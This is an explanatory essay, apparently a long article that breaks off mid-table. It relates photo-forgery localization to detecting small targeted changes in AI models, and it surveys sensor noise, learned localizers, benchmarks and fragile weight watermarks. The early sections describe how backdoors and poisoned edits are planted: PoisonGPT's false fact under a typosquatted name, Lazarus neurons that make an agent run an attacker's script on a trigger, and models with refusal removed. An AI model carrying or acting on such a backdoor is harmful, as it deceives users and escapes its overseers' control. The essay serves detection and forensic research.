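# Finding small targeted modifications inside otherwise genuine AI models

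## Small changes in photographs and in models

A targeted modification of an AI model is a small, deliberate change that leaves the rest of the model as its developers released it. It may rewrite a single fact, add a rule that applies only when a certain cue appears, or shift the model's behaviour on one topic. Detecting and locating such changes resembles image forensics, an older field that studies whether and where someone has altered a photograph. Researchers had worked on image forensics for at least 15 years when Verdoliva (2020) surveyed it in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*. Much of the research in this field concerns photographs that are genuine except for one region.

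A doctored photograph and animation that spread on social media in March 2018 appeared to show Emma Gonzalez, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution. According to PBS NewsHour's *Fabricated photo shows Parkland shooting survivor Emma Gonzalez destroying Constitution* (2018), the original, from *Teen Vogue*, shows Gonzalez tearing up a shooting-range target. Swapping one object turned a protest against gun violence into an apparent attack on the Constitution. Forensic researchers call this kind of edit splicing when the new material comes from another image, and copy-move when it comes from elsewhere in the same image. They call it inpainting when the editor covers an object with invented background.

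Huynh and Hardouin made a similar change to a language model in *PoisonGPT*. They altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI with about six billion adjustable numbers, so that it names Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models, under the account name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in the real name. The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a standard test concerning toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of moon landings, so this small difference is only limited evidence that the change is hard to detect. But few benchmarks would happen to include the one fact an attacker picked.

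A hidden rule in a model can be just as small. In November 2026 researchers at Microsoft published an attack named Lazarus, which rewrites a few of a model's neurons, small units that each compute one number. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, tried it on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that works as an agent on a computer's command line, and changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000. When a chosen string appeared in the agent's input, the model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs. The command never appeared in the harmless runs they checked. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which the agent spent three turns repairing a web server as it should. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the agent downloaded and ran an outside script. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft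 says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

### What a model consists of

A language model is a long list of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed recipe for calculating with them. The weights are arranged in rectangular tables, or *matrices*, and determine what the model computes.

The recipe begins by cutting the input text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step that one layer performs at one token as

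h(new) = h(old) + a + m

Here h is the running vector. The term a comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), which works on the vector of that token alone. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it without replacing it, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability that each item in the vocabulary is the next token. For example, after "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model predicts "Seattle".

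Neurons are in the MLP, between two matrices. The first matrix determines how strongly the current vector activates each neuron. The second holds one fixed vector per neuron, which the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains. This helps explain why Lazarus rewrites so few neurons. A rewritten neuron's activation stays near zero on ordinary text. When the trigger is present, the neuron adds a large vector that makes one particular token the top prediction, so a command of seven tokens needs about seven neurons.

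The conversion from vector to vocabulary also works on directions other than the final one. An examiner can apply it to an internal direction and get a ranked list of vocabulary items, called a *token readout*. Values computed while the model runs, such as those of the neurons and the residual stream, are called *activations*. They change with each input, whereas the weights stay the same until someone modifies them.

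Training is the usual way to modify a model. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, and they or others can then *fine-tune* it by continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The *suspect model* is the model under examination, and the *base model* is the trusted model from which it is said to derive. The *weight difference*, ΔW, is the result of subtracting a weight matrix of the base model from the matching matrix of the suspect model, entry by entry.

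### Rank and singular vectors

ΔW can be small in two different ways, which a two-by-two matrix is enough to show. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long, and it leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These two directions, scaled to length one, are the matrix's *singular vectors*. The stretching factors 3 and 1 are its *singular values*, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. (Most matrices also rotate what they stretch, so they have different singular vectors for inputs and outputs. Here the two sets are the same.) The *rank* is the number of singular values above zero, which is two here.

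If someone adds the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the sum has rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), so all four numbers are different. Yet the input (1, 1) still produces (3, 3). The input (1, −1) now produces (3, −3) instead of (1, −1), and the output for any other input changes only in proportion to how much of that direction the input contains. Because the added matrix has rank one, an examiner who looks at directions would find a single change, even though counting altered entries would suggest a total rewrite.

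LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters make use of this. Suppose a weight matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The trainer leaves it unchanged and learns two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is the change, ΔW. That takes 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many, and ΔW has a rank of at most 8. A LoRA adapter is thus a fine-tune stored as a small separate file. Public sites host hundreds of thousands of them, and many users merge one into a base model after little more than a quick check that it works.

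### Knowledge edits, backdoors and narrow fine-tunes

A *knowledge edit* is a direct change to a few weight matrices that makes a model output a different fact. Huynh and Hardouin made such an edit in PoisonGPT using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues had introduced and illustrated by making a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME does not retrain the model. It computes the vector that a middle layer's MLP forms when the model processes the subject's name, and the vector that this MLP would have to add for the model to output "Paris". It then adds a rank-one matrix to one of the MLP's two matrices so that the first vector produces the second. The edit changes one matrix out of a hundred or more, and only one direction within it.

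A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, which can be a string, a topic or some other condition. The term applies however the behaviour was planted. Lazarus writes a backdoor directly into the weights. Jane Street, a trading firm, trained backdoors into three language models and set them as a public puzzle. The three behave like ordinary chat models until someone prompts them in one specific way. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* identifies each as a DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon writes that the training apparently took 20,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip).

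Full training can change any weight in the model, and much of that change may have little to do with the backdoor. Researchers who plant backdoors to study them may therefore also train a *control model* on the same prompts but with normal answers. Changes that appear in both models come from the training itself rather than the backdoor.

A *narrow fine-tune* is further training on a small, uniform set of examples that changes one behaviour or topic. Examples include training a model on a few thousand of a company's own customer-service replies, or training it to recommend a particular drug. A narrow fine-tune needs no trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning shifts many weights slightly across many layers, while a LoRA adapter limits the shift in each weight matrix to a few directions.

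These terms overlap somewhat. "Knowledge edit" and "narrow fine-tune" describe ways of changing a model, and "backdoor" describes a kind of behaviour, so two of the labels can apply to the same model. One could even call the question about the moon PoisonGPT's trigger. The slight difference is in how the response relates to the cue. PoisonGPT's false answer about the moon responds to a question about the moon, whereas a "connection refused" error has no natural connection with running a stranger's script.

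### Five questions

An examiner with a suspect photograph or model can ask whether anyone has changed it, which part they changed, what the change does, who made the change, and whether that person was allowed to make it. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered.

*Detection* establishes that an object has changed, and *localization* establishes which part changed. A *digest* is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file does. Comparing the digests of two versions of a model file will therefore detect an edit to a single weight among billions, but it will not show which weight changed.

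Someone can know that a model has been changed without knowing what the change does. The contestants in the Jane Street puzzle knew from the start that all three models contained backdoors. They also had the complete weights, according to zxsimon, along with remote access to the models' answers and activations and a smaller practice model of 7 billion weights. They did not know the trigger or the behaviour it switches on.

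A *lineage test*, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another, can partly answer who made a change. It can identify a model's parent, but identifying the last person who changed the weights usually requires records from outside the model.

Permission is the hardest of the five to determine from the object itself. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. The makers of these models have openly removed the internal direction that leads a model to refuse requests. Each model's weights differ from the original's, so detecting a change is trivial and uninformative. Harabor and colleagues ask how a user would notice a backdoor added at the same time.

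The same difficulty arises with facts, because the same operation can plant a falsehood or correct outdated information. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of knowledge editing, describes experiments by Youssef and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on a model's hidden states and output probabilities to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones. They later trained classifiers to distinguish benign updates from malicious edits, such as those that introduce misinformation or bias. Training a classifier requires a set of examples, which an examiner facing one unfamiliar model may not have.

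The idea of treating a model as forensic evidence predates most of this work. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed a new branch of digital forensics that would collect and analyse evidence about failures in AI systems to a standard that courts accept. American courts consider, among other things, whether a method has a known error rate. Baggili and Behzadan divided the field by whether the evidence lies in the training, in the hardware and software underneath, in the application around the model, or in the model itself. They noted that someone in the supply chain may have manipulated or replaced the model itself. They wanted methods to authenticate models and to find "model malware" such as backdoors, as well as a "model ballistics" that would identify a model's type and makers much as a ballistics expert identifies a gun.

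Several of their questions match the ones above: whether malicious action caused the failure, who is responsible, and where it took place. But their investigations start after somebody notices a failure, while the owner of a model with a dormant backdoor has to decide whether to look without having seen one. Their "where" also refers to the failure, and they did not ask which weights an intruder had changed.

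### What the examiner has to compare with

Alterations are easiest to find when the examiner has a trusted copy of the original. In September 2026, a picture of Alice Weidel, leader of the German party AfD, circulated on social media with the shadow of a microphone falling across her upper lip like a moustache. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) compared it with the original photograph from 2016, which shows the microphone but no shadow on her face. The comparison showed that the picture had been altered, and where, without any analysis of pixels. With a model, an examiner can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, and TechRadar notes that such a comparison would expose even the tiniest alteration of the Lazarus kind. This method works only if the copy is the right one and nobody has tampered with it too.

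Without a trusted copy, an examiner must work from the picture or model itself. Verdoliva sorts the older image methods by how much prior knowledge they need. Blind methods use only the picture in question and search it for internal anomalies. One-class methods also use a collection of untouched pictures, sometimes from the same camera, to establish what is normal. Supervised methods learn from examples of both genuine and manipulated pictures. In principle, the same range of methods can be applied to models. The scanner for hidden backdoors in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) is one attempt. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can pick out the anomalous weights that Lazarus leaves.

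An examiner who starts without a copy of the original model can sometimes get one. The organisers of the Jane Street puzzle did not tell contestants that the models were versions of DeepSeek-V3. Anyone who works that out can download DeepSeek's published weights and subtract them from the weights of the puzzle models.

The remaining possibility is that someone prepared the object before any tampering. A *fragile watermark* is a mark that the maker embeds in the object and that breaks when anyone alters it. If each piece of the object has its own mark, the broken marks show where the alteration is. Someone must also record a digest while the file is still genuine, but doing so doesn't change the file. Baggili and Behzadan thought digests were more reliable for models, because attackers may tamper with watermarks or forge them. Image researchers call methods that need such preparation active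 and all others passive. News photographs from unknown sources have seldom been prepared in these ways, which is one reason so much of image forensics is passive.

### The argument from photographs to models

Image forensics would be most useful to someone examining a model in the passive case, where there is no copy to compare against and no mark to check. The examiner would hope to find an edit as one might in a photograph, by looking for the place where some regularity breaks off. This reasoning depends on four premises.

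1. An untouched object carries a regular trace throughout. A *forensic trace* is a regularity left by the process that made an object, which a later edit may disturb. Most digital cameras, for instance, record a single colour at each point of the sensor and fill in the others from neighbouring points, and Verdoliva describes the faint periodic pattern that this leaves across the picture. The process that makes a model is training. Its trace would have to be something statistical, such as the usual spread of singular values in a layer's matrices or the usual range of a neuron's activations. An examiner with a trusted copy can do without this premise, since subtraction shows the difference directly.

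2. A small edit disturbs the trace in a bounded part. A pasted object can bring along the pattern of a different camera, and it may also differ from its surroundings in lighting, noise or colour balance, as *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* (2025) points out. The premise supposes that the editor left the rest of the picture alone. It does not cover *full regeneration*, in which a generative model redraws every pixel although only one region changes in meaning. For a model, someone must first decide what counts as a part. It could be a layer, a matrix, a neuron or a direction, and the matrix of four numbers above shows that the choice matters: the edit to it was bounded if one counts directions and unbounded if one counts entries.

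3. An examiner can tell the disturbance from honest processing. Photographers crop, brighten and sharpen, and social networks compress what their users upload. The owners of models fine-tune them, merge adapters into them and quantize them, which means rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Rounding alone can alter nearly every number in the file.

4. The part that the examiner finds is the part that carries the altered meaning or behaviour. In the picture of Gonzalez the new pixels and the new meaning are in the same place, the sheet of paper. Nandi and Natarajan (2026), in *Can Image Splicing and Copy-Move Forgery Be Detected by the Same Model?*, consider a less simple picture, in which a forger has duplicated an act of violence within a peaceful crowd. They hold that marking the forged region alone can mislead a viewer, and their system therefore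 labels the region that served as the source as well. With ROME the place of the edit is no accident: Meng and colleagues chose it after experiments that traced the recall of facts to the MLPs of the middle layers. Nobody chooses a place when training a backdoor into a model. Training moves whichever weights reduce the error on the examples, and it takes an experiment to find out whether the weights that moved most are the ones on which the behaviour depends.

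## How altered regions are located in photographs

An examiner who has neither the original photograph nor a mark embedded in it beforehand can still locate an edit if the untouched parts of the picture share some regularity that the edited part lacks. One such regularity comes from the camera's sensor, a grid of tiny light detectors, one for each pixel. Flaws in the silicon make some detectors slightly more sensitive than others. These differences are stable over time and vary from one sensor to the next, so every picture from a given camera contains the same faint pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). The tutorial *Digital image forensics* describes PRNU as in effect an unintentional watermark that survives compression and filtering.

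### Sensor noise, step by step

Chen, Fridrich and colleagues (2007), in *Imaging Sensor Noise as Digital X-Ray for Revealing Forgeries*, reduce the workings of a camera to a formula that, apart from a constant, amounts to

I = I0 + I0·K + noise

Here I is the recorded picture, I0 is what a perfect sensor would have recorded, and K is the pattern, a number close to zero for each pixel. If K is 0.01 at some pixel, that pixel records 202 where a perfect one would record 200. The last term covers random disturbances, which differ from shot to shot. Because K multiplies the brightness, very dark areas contain almost none of the pattern. Overexposed areas contain none, since every pixel there records the same maximum value.

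The examiner first estimates K from other pictures from the same camera. A denoising filter F smooths each picture I, and subtracting the smoothed version leaves the *noise residual*, W = I − F(I). The residual contains the pattern, random noise and traces of the scene, especially around edges. Only the pattern is the same in every residual, so averaging many residuals brings it out. Chen and colleagues give bright pixels more weight by summing W·I over all the pictures at each position and dividing by the sum of I².

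Estimates differ on how many pictures this takes. Chen and colleagues used 30 pictures of blue sky or an evenly lit surface, and thought about 50 ordinary ones would work as well. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, used 300 and recommended more than 50. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, puts the number at 10 to 20, depending on the camera and the scenes.

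The examiner then computes the residual W of the suspect picture and places a square window over part of it. Within the window, the examiner correlates W with I·K, the pattern as it should appear at that brightness. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is somewhat above zero where the pattern is present and differs from zero only by chance where someone has pasted in other material. The examiner moves the window across the picture, recording each result at the window's central pixel to build a map. A forged object appears as a patch where the correlation is missing.

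This test also detects material from the same camera, because its pattern is in the wrong position. In one of their six forgeries, Lukáš and colleagues copied a duck to another spot in the same picture. In another, they replaced a man's head with his head from a second photo.

Researchers selected the suspicious region of each forgery by hand and measured how well it correlated with the camera's noise pattern. They compared that correlation with those of 9,000 regions from nine other cameras, and treated the region as genuine only if fewer than one in a thousand regions without the pattern would correlate as well. All six forged regions failed this test, even after JPEG compression at quality 70. The region that came closest to passing was a person pasted in from another camera's picture. At quality 70, about one in 200 regions without the pattern would have correlated as well.

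Dark, overexposed or finely textured areas have low correlations even when unaltered, so a low correlation doesn't prove forgery. Chen and colleagues therefore predict the correlation each window would have if nobody had altered it, using its brightness, its texture and how much processing has flattened it. They mark a pixel as altered only if both the correlation is below a threshold that windows without the pattern rarely exceed, and an unaltered window of the same kind would have less than a 1% chance of falling below that threshold.

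In a test on more than 400 untouched photographs, the procedure gave false alarms only for pictures that combined overexposed backgrounds with dark areas, such as bright sky behind a mesh of black branches.

### Why small regions are hard to find

The window size limits what the map can show. A correlation over n pixels is essentially an average of n products. If the pattern is absent and the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, those products average roughly zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n.

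Suppose the true correlation is 0.05 in untouched parts of a picture and zero in forged parts. A window of 32 by 32 pixels contains 1,024 pixels, so the measured correlation has a standard deviation of 1/32, or about 0.031, which puts 0.05 only 1.6 standard deviations from zero. If the examiner sets the threshold halfway between, at 0.025, about one untouched window in five will fall below it and about one forged window in five will land above it. A window of 128 by 128 pixels contains 16,384 pixels, which reduces the standard deviation to 1/128. The true value of 0.05 is then 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and the same threshold misclassifies fewer than one window in a thousand.

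But a large window blurs the map. A forged region of 32 by 32 pixels fills only a sixteenth of the larger window and lowers the correlation there from 0.05 to about 0.047, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues chose 128 by 128 as a compromise for pictures of a million pixels or more. They also discarded any marked region smaller than 64 by 64, although an altered face in a crowd could easily be that small.

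### What sensor noise tolerates

Ordinary retouching doesn't trigger the test because, according to Chen and colleagues, adjusting brightness or contrast, sharpening, softening and recolouring all leave the pattern in place. An examiner can deal with cropping and resizing by applying the same operation to K, if it is known or can be worked out. JPEG compression weakens the pattern, so Chen and colleagues advise fitting the prediction step on pictures similar in quality to the suspect one.

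This tolerance may let through edits that change what a picture conveys without pasting anything in, such as darkening part of a face. The shadow across Alice Weidel's lip in the altered 2016 photograph might go undetected, depending on how the forger made it.

The larger limitation is that the method needs the camera, or other pictures from it. *A novel framework for image forgery localization* (2013) deals with a collection in which each picture could in principle come from a different camera. It sorts the training pictures into clusters by their noise residuals, so that each cluster could stand in for one camera. This does not help with a single picture from an unknown source.

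### Compression traces and learned fingerprints

JPEG compression leaves traces that can help locate an altered region without the camera that took the photograph. The compression divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave. Material pasted from another file has often been rounded differently, or on a grid that doesn't line up with the rest of the picture. CAT-Net, a neural network from 2021, learns to find these mismatches using both the rounded values and the visible picture.

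These traces are particularly useful in scanned receipts and certificates, but what a network learns about them may not transfer. Du, Zhu and colleagues, in *ForensicHub*, trained ten localizers on one large collection of doctored documents and tested them on that collection and on four others. The best, FFDN, uses compression traces and scored 0.81 on the familiar collection but only 0.30 on the others. CAT-Net fell from 0.72 to 0.30. PSCC-Net, which has no special component for compression, started at 0.43 and barely fell, to 0.41. (The scores are F1, explained below, where 1 is perfect.)

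Other researchers trained networks to extract a fingerprint directly. Noiseprint, from 2018, takes a single picture, suppresses the scene and outputs the pattern left by the processing inside that *model* of camera. *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), by the same developers, describes the output as a strong pattern with weak noise, in which an examiner can often see the anomaly by eye. PRNU, by contrast, is a weak signal that leftover image content easily obscures, as Verdoliva notes. Noiseprint can also work without other pictures from the camera. However, it can't distinguish two cameras of the same model, and its developers warn against treating it as a substitute for PRNU. TruFor, from 2023, combines a learned fingerprint of this kind with the visible picture and looks for regions that don't match the rest of the image.

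All these traces come from cameras and files. An object that a generative model adds to a photograph did not come from a camera, so more recent systems look for signs of the generator. *Detective SAM* (Lek, Van Schaik and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system built on SAM2, a large network that outlines objects in pictures. The system makes a copy of the suspect picture with added blur and noise, and SAM2 converts both the original and the copy into internal features. Earlier work had found that blur and noise shift the features of images from diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, in a distinctive way. Small added networks turn the two sets of features into a heatmap of suspicious places, and SAM2 turns the heatmap into an outline.

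In validation tests, using the disturbed copy raised the overlap between the system's outlines and the true ones from 0.36 to 0.51. Lek and colleagues limit the system to edits made by diffusion models, and say that locating pasted or copied regions would need other signals and broader training.

### How researchers score a localizer

A localizer's map labels each pixel as forged or genuine. *Precision* is the share of marked pixels that really are forged, and *recall* is the share of forged pixels that the localizer marked. Pixel-level F1 combines them:

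F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a forged region has 10,000 pixels, and a localizer marks 8,000 pixels, 6,000 of them inside the region. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. A related measure, *intersection over union* (IoU), divides the number of correctly marked pixels by the number that are forged, marked, or both, which gives 6,000 out of 12,000, or 0.5.

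Plain accuracy is less informative, because most pixels in an edited picture are genuine and easy to label correctly. In one of the tests described below, PSCC-Net labelled 91% of pixels correctly but had a mean IoU of only 0.62.

F1 doesn't work for unaltered pictures. With no altered pixels to find, a map that marks anything scores zero, and the score for an empty map is undefined. Many benchmarks therefore average F1 over altered pictures only, and some contain no unaltered ones. Du and colleagues' inventory lists 920 altered pictures and no unaltered ones for CASIAv1, a standard test set, and 170,000 altered and no unaltered ones for Doctamper, a document collection. Such tests don't penalize a localizer for marking regions in unaltered photographs, even if it does so every time.

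An examiner needs to know how often a localizer marks something in an untouched picture, and an F1 score computed only on forgeries doesn't measure this. If one picture in a thousand is doctored and the localizer marks something in 2% of the untouched ones, it will produce about 20 false alarms for every forgery. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a version of Detective SAM for real use should also be trained on authentic pictures to reduce such errors.

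### When the editor redraws the whole picture

The methods so far assume that the rest of the picture is still the original. AI editors that use full regeneration break this assumption. The user selects a region and types what should appear there, and the model generates a whole new picture, using the old one as a guide. Some editing programs then paste the new region back into the original photograph, which produces an ordinary splice.

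In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) saved many of their edits in both forms, so that the new object is the same and only the surroundings differ. They made 271,788 edited pictures from 3,124 photographs, using six editors: Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL, Adobe Firefly and three versions of FLUX.1. In some pictures the selected region was an object such as a cat. In others it was a randomly placed rectangle, and the model received no description of what to put there.

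They tested eight localizers. Five did poorly even on splices, with average F1 scores of 0.18 or less. The three that worked were CAT-Net, TruFor and MMFusion, which combines several traces. These are their average F1 scores:

| Localizer | Spliced, object | Spliced, random box | Regenerated, object | Regenerated, random box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
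| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The averages for the two forms cover slightly different sets of editors, but the gap between them also appears within a single editor. On object edits by Stable Diffusion 2, CAT-Net scored 0.89 on the spliced form and 0.04 on the regenerated form. Since the new object is the same in both, the lower score must come from the loss of the original surroundings.

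Mareen and colleagues also tested 17 detectors that classify whole pictures as synthetic or genuine. They report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine picture, so 0.5 is chance. Many of the 17 detected regeneration easily. B-Free, for example, reached 1.00 on object edits by Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, and between 0.85 and 0.88 on those by FLUX.1. But these detectors give one score for the whole picture, so they can't show which part changed in meaning. They also consistently fail on spliced pictures, where most of the content is authentic.

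Earlier studies that Mareen and colleagues cite found that such detectors also react to authentic photographs that a generative model has processed without changing the content. The detectors might therefore label both a regenerated holiday picture and a regenerated forgery as synthetic, and the label would not show which one was forged.

The same loss can happen after the edit. Mareen and colleagues took spliced pictures, enlarged them by a factor of four with Real-ESRGAN, a popular AI upscaler, and shrank them back. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.07 and TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22. Enlarging and shrinking with conventional interpolation lowered the scores far less, and CAT-Net still scored 0.73. Someone might upscale a photo to make it look sharper, with no intention of hiding an edit.

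However, regeneration doesn't destroy every difference between content that the model invented and content that it copied. After Mareen and colleagues trained MMFusion further on regenerated pictures from Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and FLUX.1, its average F1 on such pictures rose from 0.13 to 0.74. But when they trained it on object edits by FLUX.1 alone, it scored at least 0.78 on object edits by each FLUX.1 version and only 0.10 on those by Stable Diffusion 2.

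The networks also learned cues other than traces of editing. Mareen and colleagues trained a version of TruFor only on pictures with a replaced object, then tested it on a photograph of a tennis player with a regenerated box in the background. The changes to a sign there were noticeable, but TruFor marked the tennis racket instead. The training pictures included no edited rackets, so the model had apparently learned that edits tend to fall on prominent objects. Adding random boxes to the training pictures reduced this bias.

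### Unfamiliar editors and edits by instruction

A localizer in use will have to handle edits from tools that didn't exist when it was trained. *NeXT-IMDL* (2025) collected 558,269 pictures edited with 32 tools and tested 11 detectors, six of which can locate edits. It trained each detector on one part of the collection and tested it on others, varying the editing tool, the type of edit, the subject and the size of the edited region.

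The strongest localizer was MaskCLIP, which combines two large pretrained vision networks. After training on edits that add an object, it reached an intersection over union (IoU) between 0.57 and 0.80 on objects added by three tools. It scored no higher than 0.12 on any of 17 sets of edits that removed or replaced objects. When trained on pictures of people, it scored 0.39 on people and 0.12 on animals. When trained on one of three size classes, it scored 0.63 on that class and 0.07 on the class at the opposite end of the size range.

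Training on removals transferred better than training on additions. The researchers think this is because a removal leaves no conspicuous new object to detect, so the network has to learn the traces of the filling itself. The tennis racket example is consistent with this explanation.

Detective SAM averaged an IoU of 0.35 on four test collections that played no part in its training, against 0.25 for TruFor, the best of seven competitors. But on edits by Nano Banana, Google's image editor and the newest in the test, it scored only 0.19, and TruFor scored 0.03. Lek and colleagues then trained it further on 500 edits each from two other recent editors, FLUX and Qwen. Its scores on those two rose from about 0.2 to more than 0.4, and its score on Nano Banana rose to 0.27. The whole system can be trained in two hours on one high-end chip, so frequent updates are practical, but each update has to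 wait until someone has examples from the new editor.

Some image editors work from a written instruction alone, such as "replace the dog with a cat". The user selects no region, so there is no record of which pixels were supposed to change. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LocateEdit-Bench*, made 231,000 such edits with four editors. To establish the correct region for each picture, they had a language model name the edited object and a segmentation model outline it.

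Every localizer did reasonably well after training on all four editors. SegFormer, an ordinary network for dividing pictures into objects, with no forensic component, did best, with an F1 of 0.87 and an IoU of 0.77. PSCC-Net, which relies more on low-level anomalies, reached an F1 of 0.76 and an IoU of 0.62. Wu and colleagues conclude that locating these edits requires understanding the scene as well as detecting low-level traces.

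A network could also score well on this benchmark without detecting any trace of editing, by picking the object that a user would most likely want to change. The correct answer is always the outline of a whole object, and outlining objects is what SegFormer does best. Wu and colleagues offer evidence of a real trace in pictures from one editor, where the edited objects were darker and less colourful than their backgrounds. But objects often differ from their backgrounds in untouched photographs too, so a comparison with unedited objects would be more convincing. Scores also dropped substantially when the team trained the localizers on one editor and tested them on another. A change of editor should matter less if the networks were only picking likely objects, so they probably also learned to detect traces of editing.

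Compression and blur moderately reduced the accuracy of the better localizers. At JPEG quality 75, SegFormer's IoU fell from 0.77 to 0.72. Slight blurring lowered it to 0.73 and cut PSCC-Net's F1 from 0.76 to 0.50. These figures come from edited pictures, so they measure missed or misplaced edits, not how often a localizer marks an unedited picture that has been compressed, which a newspaper's picture desk would want to know.

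### Where the four premises hold

The first premise, that an untouched object carries a regular trace throughout, holds for most photographs taken with a camera, although the trace has gaps in dark, overexposed and finely textured areas. An examiner may also be unable to read the trace, for example when no other pictures from the same camera are available.

The second premise is that a small edit disturbs the trace only in a bounded part of the picture. This holds for splices and for objects copied within a picture, provided the altered region is large enough for statistical analysis. It fails in this form when a generator regenerates the whole picture, because the generator's trace then appears everywhere. The parts the generator invented still differ from the parts it copied, but so far examiners can use that difference only for generators whose output they have trained on, or for close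 relatives of those generators.

Whether an examiner can tell an edit from legitimate processing depends on the type of processing. Chen and colleagues report that the sensor pattern survives changes in brightness and colour, but they measured false alarms only on untouched JPEG photographs. AI upscaling can erase the traces that newer localizers depend on. There is much less evidence on how often these localizers raise false alarms than on how often they find forgeries.

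The fourth premise is that the altered part of a picture is also the part that carries the altered meaning. This is nearly true by definition for a splice, apart from cases like the duplicated act of violence in a crowd. It fails when the whole picture is regenerated, because a perfect map of the changed pixels would cover everything and the examiner would still have to find the one object that matters. Without a signed edit history, the examiner can rely only on the faint difference between invented and copied content and a judgement about which object someone would have wanted to change.

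## Image techniques applied directly to network weights

Of all image techniques, researchers have carried the fragile watermark over most directly to neural networks. It is added to an object in advance so that later tampering can be detected. In a greyscale picture, each pixel is usually an eight-bit number from 0 to 255. Changing the last bit turns a brightness of 200 into 201, which nobody can see, so the maker can use the last bits to store a check value computed from the others. If someone later edits the picture, the other bits change and the stored value no longer matches them. The last digits of a network's weights also have little effect, so the same approach should work there.

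According to *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024), developers embedded the first network watermarks, in 2017, to prove ownership. These marks had to be *robust*, meaning that they survived when a thief fine-tuned or compressed a stolen copy. Fragile marks first appeared in 2019.

### From blocks of pixels to blocks of weights

In 2020 Guan and colleagues used histogram shifting to hide a network's digest in its own weights. This image technique frees certain values to carry hidden bits and lets the examiner restore the original exactly after reading them. *DeepiSign* (2021) hides a secret and its digest in an image classifier, but a single digest can't show where a change was made.

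The technique for locating changes to network weights came from an image method that needed little adaptation. *Fragile watermarking using Karhunen-Loève transform*, by Botta, Cavagnino and Pomponiu, marks pictures block by block. It computes a set of coefficients for each block, using a transform that depends on a secret key image, and adjusts the block until some of the coefficients contain a pseudo-random message. Rounding can spoil the message, so the method compensates for rounding with a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. If a block contains the wrong message, somebody has altered it.

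Two of the three then applied the same transform to networks in *NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021), which divides the weights into blocks and puts the marks in the lowest bits. Gao, Cheng and Yin point out that NeuNAC misses some changes, which is a serious weakness in a method that has access to every weight.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *DNN self-embedding watermarking*, applied another image technique, self-embedding, to network weights. A self-embedded picture carries a reduced copy of its own content, so an examiner can partly repair an altered region. Zhao and colleagues replaced the last 12 bits of every 32-bit weight with check bits and information about other weights. In their tests, the scheme detected all the tampering and located it to within a block.

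### A check inside every weight

Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, narrowed the location to a single weight. Their scheme uses the standard 32-bit format, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (a power of two) and 23 for the fraction. The format stores 0.05, for example, as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, with the fraction bits holding the 0.6. Gao and colleagues divide the 32 bits as follows:

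| Bits | Use |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Protected: the sign, the exponent and the first two fraction bits |
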